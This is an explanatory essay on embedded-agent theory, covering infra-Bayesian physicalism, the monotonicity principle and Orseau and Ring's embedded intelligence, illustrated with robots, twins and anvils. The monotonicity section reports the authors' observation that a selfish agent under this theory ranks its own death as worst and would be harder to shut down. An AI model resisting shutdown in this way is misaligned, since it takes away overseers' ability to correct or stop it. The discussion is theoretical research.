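Dai suggested that a preprocessor could convert the sensor data into a fixed digital format for updateless decision theory to use. Yudkowsky asked what would happen when somebody added a new sensor. He thought it more natural to let the agent treat any event in its memory chips as an observation, which again requires a bridge hypothesis.

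The second item on Yudkowsky's list is the most serious one for an agent watching its twins. An intact twin clearly runs the algorithm and a heap of rubble does not, but the answer is less clear for a robot with an overheated processor, which might produce the right output nine times in ten. Another commenter thought that the agent need not identify its instances explicitly. It could look for proofs of statements such as "if my algorithm computes this policy, this universe has that value", and a proof about the whole universe would already take the overheated robot into account. But a real agent has no hope of finding such proofs about a room full of robots, so a module for mathematical intuition would have to replace them. Dai's theory has no separate bridge and relies on this module to do the same job, but Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody has one yet.

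### Which programs a universe runs

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, gives a definite test for whether a universe runs a given program. Each hypothesis in the paper describes the state of the physical world, in any terms from tennis balls to quantum fields, and lists what every program outputs. Only one such list is correct, but no agent has time to run every program, so an agent can be as uncertain about the list as about the weather.

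The two parts can depend on each other. Someone who starts a long calculation on a computer does not know the answer or what number the screen will show, but does know that the two will match.

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained to the interviewer, Daniel Filan, how to test whether a universe runs a program. The test compares how the physical world would look if the program output 0 with how it would look if the program output 1. If the world would look completely different, the universe runs the program. If it would look the same, nothing shows that it does.

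There are cases in between. Suppose that a lamp has a 90% chance of being green if a program outputs 0 and a 30% chance if it outputs 1, and is otherwise red. The two predictions overlap by

$$\min(0.9,\,0.3)+\min(0.1,\,0.7)=0.4$$

so the probability that the universe does not run the program is at most 40%.

Testing whether the universe is running a program takes more than ordinary probabilities. Kosoy remarks in the comments on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that the answer for "2+2" is always yes, and that with ordinary probabilities the test gives much the same answer for every program. The agent instead needs to represent its uncertainty about outputs with a set of probability distributions, which it does not rank, and judge each policy by the worst distribution in the set. This approach to uncertainty is the "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory.

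An agent can use the test to find itself if it knows its own source code. The code is a program that takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent imagines that its code responds to a red room by lifting the left hand, and then by lifting the right. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, then under that hypothesis the universe runs the code on that input, and the agent should expect to see a red room.

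### What an anvil stops

The same test defines death without a special symbol, a halting program or a bridge that returns "no experience". We can imagine the code responding to a history in which the robot has dropped the anvil and its camera has gone black, either by raising the arm or by lowering it.

| What happened to the robot | Does the world depend on the code's output? | Does the universe run the code on this history? |
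|---|---|---|
| Somebody put the lens cap on | Yes, the arm moves differently | Yes |
| The lens cap is on and the arm's motor has burnt out | Yes, the memory chips differ | Yes |
| The anvil crushed the processor | No | Nothing shows that it does |
| The anvil crushed the processor, but a backup elsewhere continues from the same history | Yes, the backup's memory differs | Yes |

Seeing darkness and seeing nothing at all are therefore different facts about the world, though a program that predicts camera images might represent both as a row of zeros. A robot that someone switches off and on again also survives. Kosoy told Filan that the theory requires a continuous sequence of actions and observations, which sleep or an anaesthetic does not break.

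Twins are useful to this agent because its hypotheses are about physics and programs, with no separate account of what happens to "me". If it sees that nothing in a crushed twin depends on the code any more, it will favour physical laws that imply the same about its own casing. Any exemption for its own casing would have to be part of those laws. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* uses the example of a towel thrown over a camera to show how this differs from a Cartesian agent. A Cartesian agent can use a simple hypothesis in which the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels go black, since "all pixels black" is a short description of its input. For a physicalist agent, this law is very contrived, because a camera is a complicated object with no special role in physics.

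The same goes for an anvil that fills the camera's view. In the physicalist theory, the hypothesis that the agent will keep seeing black forever, with no machine to run it, needs roughly as many extra bits as the agent's own source code. If the source code is 10,000 bits long, the hypothesis is less probable by a factor with more than 3,000 digits. For the 20-bit exceptions in the earlier examples, the factor was about a million.

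AIXI cannot simply adopt this way of thinking, because it is uncomputable and so has no source code to look for. A Cartesian agent that does have source code could in principle learn to predict as a physicalist would, but its prior would have to specify that code. Kosoy and Appel conclude that highly intelligent Cartesian agents give physicalism a small prior probability and would need a lot of data to learn it. They add that intelligent physicalist agents have the same difficulty learning dualism.

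### A surviving twin as insurance

Crushed twins also affect this agent in a way unrelated to evidence. Kosoy and Appel's theory distinguishes universes that run the agent's code on a given history from those that do not, but it does not count copies, because Kosoy sees no principled way to do so. Two servers in separate rooms seem to hold two copies of a program, but it is unclear whether one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors also holds two.

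Kosoy and Appel give a selfish agent a loss function, a score it tries to keep low, that depends only on the best-off of the histories it lives through. A history that breaks off early is scored as if it had continued in the worst possible way. Suppose a robot's life would have a loss of 5 if it left the anvil alone, and being crushed counts as 10. If the robot is the only one in the room, it doesn't drop the anvil on itself. But if a twin with the same code is about to have a life with a loss of 2, the score is 2 whether or not the first robot is crushed, so the robot has no reason to leave the anvil alone. If spare parts from its casing would lower the twin's loss to 1.9, it drops the anvil on itself.

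Each twin that breaks removes some of this insurance, and the last working robot has to look after itself. This odd behaviour comes from the loss function, which takes the minimum loss over programs. Kosoy says one could add up the losses instead, but chose the minimum because it seemed less extreme. With a suitable sum, the agent would also care about losing a robot whose twin was doing better.

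### The monotonicity problem

The theory has another consequence that is harder to avoid. The agent can never prefer that the universe run fewer programs, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. Kosoy gives the example of an agent whose only possible experiences are being in a red room and being in a green room. The agent must value having both experiences at least as much as having either one, and either one at least as much as having neither. An agent that would rather not exist than be in a red room would violate the principle.

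The agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it is not, because its description of the world in terms of quantum fields might leave out something smaller that is running the program. Since the agent assumes the worst, if it wanted a program not to run, it would always assume that the program was running anyway and could do nothing about it.

For the same reason, the agent can never be sure that the anvil would end it, since its code might still be running in some unknown layer of physics. A selfish agent is still careful, because its worst case is that the code has stopped, and it acts as though that were true. Martin and colleagues' agent sought death when its rewards were negative, but a selfish monotonic agent ranks death as the worst outcome however bad its life is. Kosoy and Appel note that this would make such an agent harder to shut down.

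They admit that people do not seem to have preferences like these, and offer several responses. Humans may be imperfect physicalists, something may be wrong with the formalism, or perhaps we should simply accept the principle. They also suggest that an agent must always be uncertain about what follows death, because "every death is the agent's first death", so someone who seems to prefer death to a bad life may just be giving some probability to an afterlife. An agent with twins has less reason for this uncertainty, since each crushed twin ran the same code and its death was in that sense an earlier death of the same agent. But no history in the agent's memory continues past one of those deaths, so the twins cannot remove the uncertainty completely.

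*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, a critique from 2023, traces the problem to the worst-case rule rather than to physicalism. An infra-Bayesian agent in effect assumes that a malevolent deity called Murphy controls whatever it is uncertain about. The critique argues that this assumption, with some reasonable additional ones, produces the principle, and that the principle is a significant flaw because creating people who suffer is bad. Kosoy reviewed the theory about a year after publishing it and called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection, but still considered the theory the best guess about how an agent inside the world should learn.

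In the original version, a hypothesis that allows for the universe running certain programs must also allow for it running more. Kosoy later replaced this principle with a weaker requirement that which programs the universe runs must not depend on the output of a program it does not run. A physical theory then yields a hypothesis in which the universe runs only the programs it has to. The agent can now be confident that the anvil would stop its code, and can consider that better or worse than living on. The designer therefore again has to choose a loss function that makes the agent want to survive, or at least not want to die.

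### The agent as bits on the world's tape

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go further and stop modelling the agent as separate from its environment. They point out that the usual agent is immortal because its environment doesn't perform its computations. In the first stage of their proposal, the environment can rewrite the agent's code and memory, but an outside machine still runs the code. In the second, the environment also runs the code. The agent is then just some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world.

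If $\pi_t$ stands for those bits at step $t$, the value of a history is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

where $\rho$ is the designers' best model of the world, $u$ measures how well things are going, and $\gamma_t$ is the importance of step $t$. The best agent is the starting program $\pi_1$, up to a maximum length, that has the highest value. The formula contains no actions and no percepts. The designers make the only real choice, when they write the first program, and Orseau and Ring observe that the designers are part of the environment as well.

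Their example is a world like the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a square of cells, and it scores 1 for every step that its "heart", a particular pattern inside it, survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart, so the best starting square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest.

A twin can matter here even if the agent has no beliefs about itself. Suppose two kinds of glider are approaching, only one kind destroys hearts, and the designers don't know which. A square that always dodges the same kind lasts 1,000 steps if the guess is right and 10 if it is wrong, or 505 on average. Another square waits to see which kind destroys a neighbouring heart and then dodges that kind. If it has a one-in-ten chance of being hit while it waits, it lasts 901 steps on average. Orseau and Ring's definition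 selects the second square if its program is short enough. The rules of the grid apply to every cell, so they already include the law that the two hearts share.

A program that drops anvils on itself scores badly, whatever it believes about its ports or about having a soul. The definition also doesn't address the difficulties an agent may have in reasoning about itself. Orseau and Ring write that the best agent "may, or may not, deal with self reference". Anyone who tries to write such an agent still faces these difficulties. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announces a follow-up by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, an agent that treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment can reason its way into putting off an important task forever.

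Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture all the problems of being part of the world, but complain that it makes too few assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence. The glider example supports them, because the definition favours a program that learns from its neighbour's death but does not explain how the program should learn, and the preference depends entirely on what the designers put into $\rho$. Orseau and Ring themselves write that "we greatly lack insight into" $\rho$, that is, into the universe we live in. They also list what it means for an agent to live and to die among the questions their framework allows people to ask, but leave it unanswered because it depends on where the agent ends and its environment begins.
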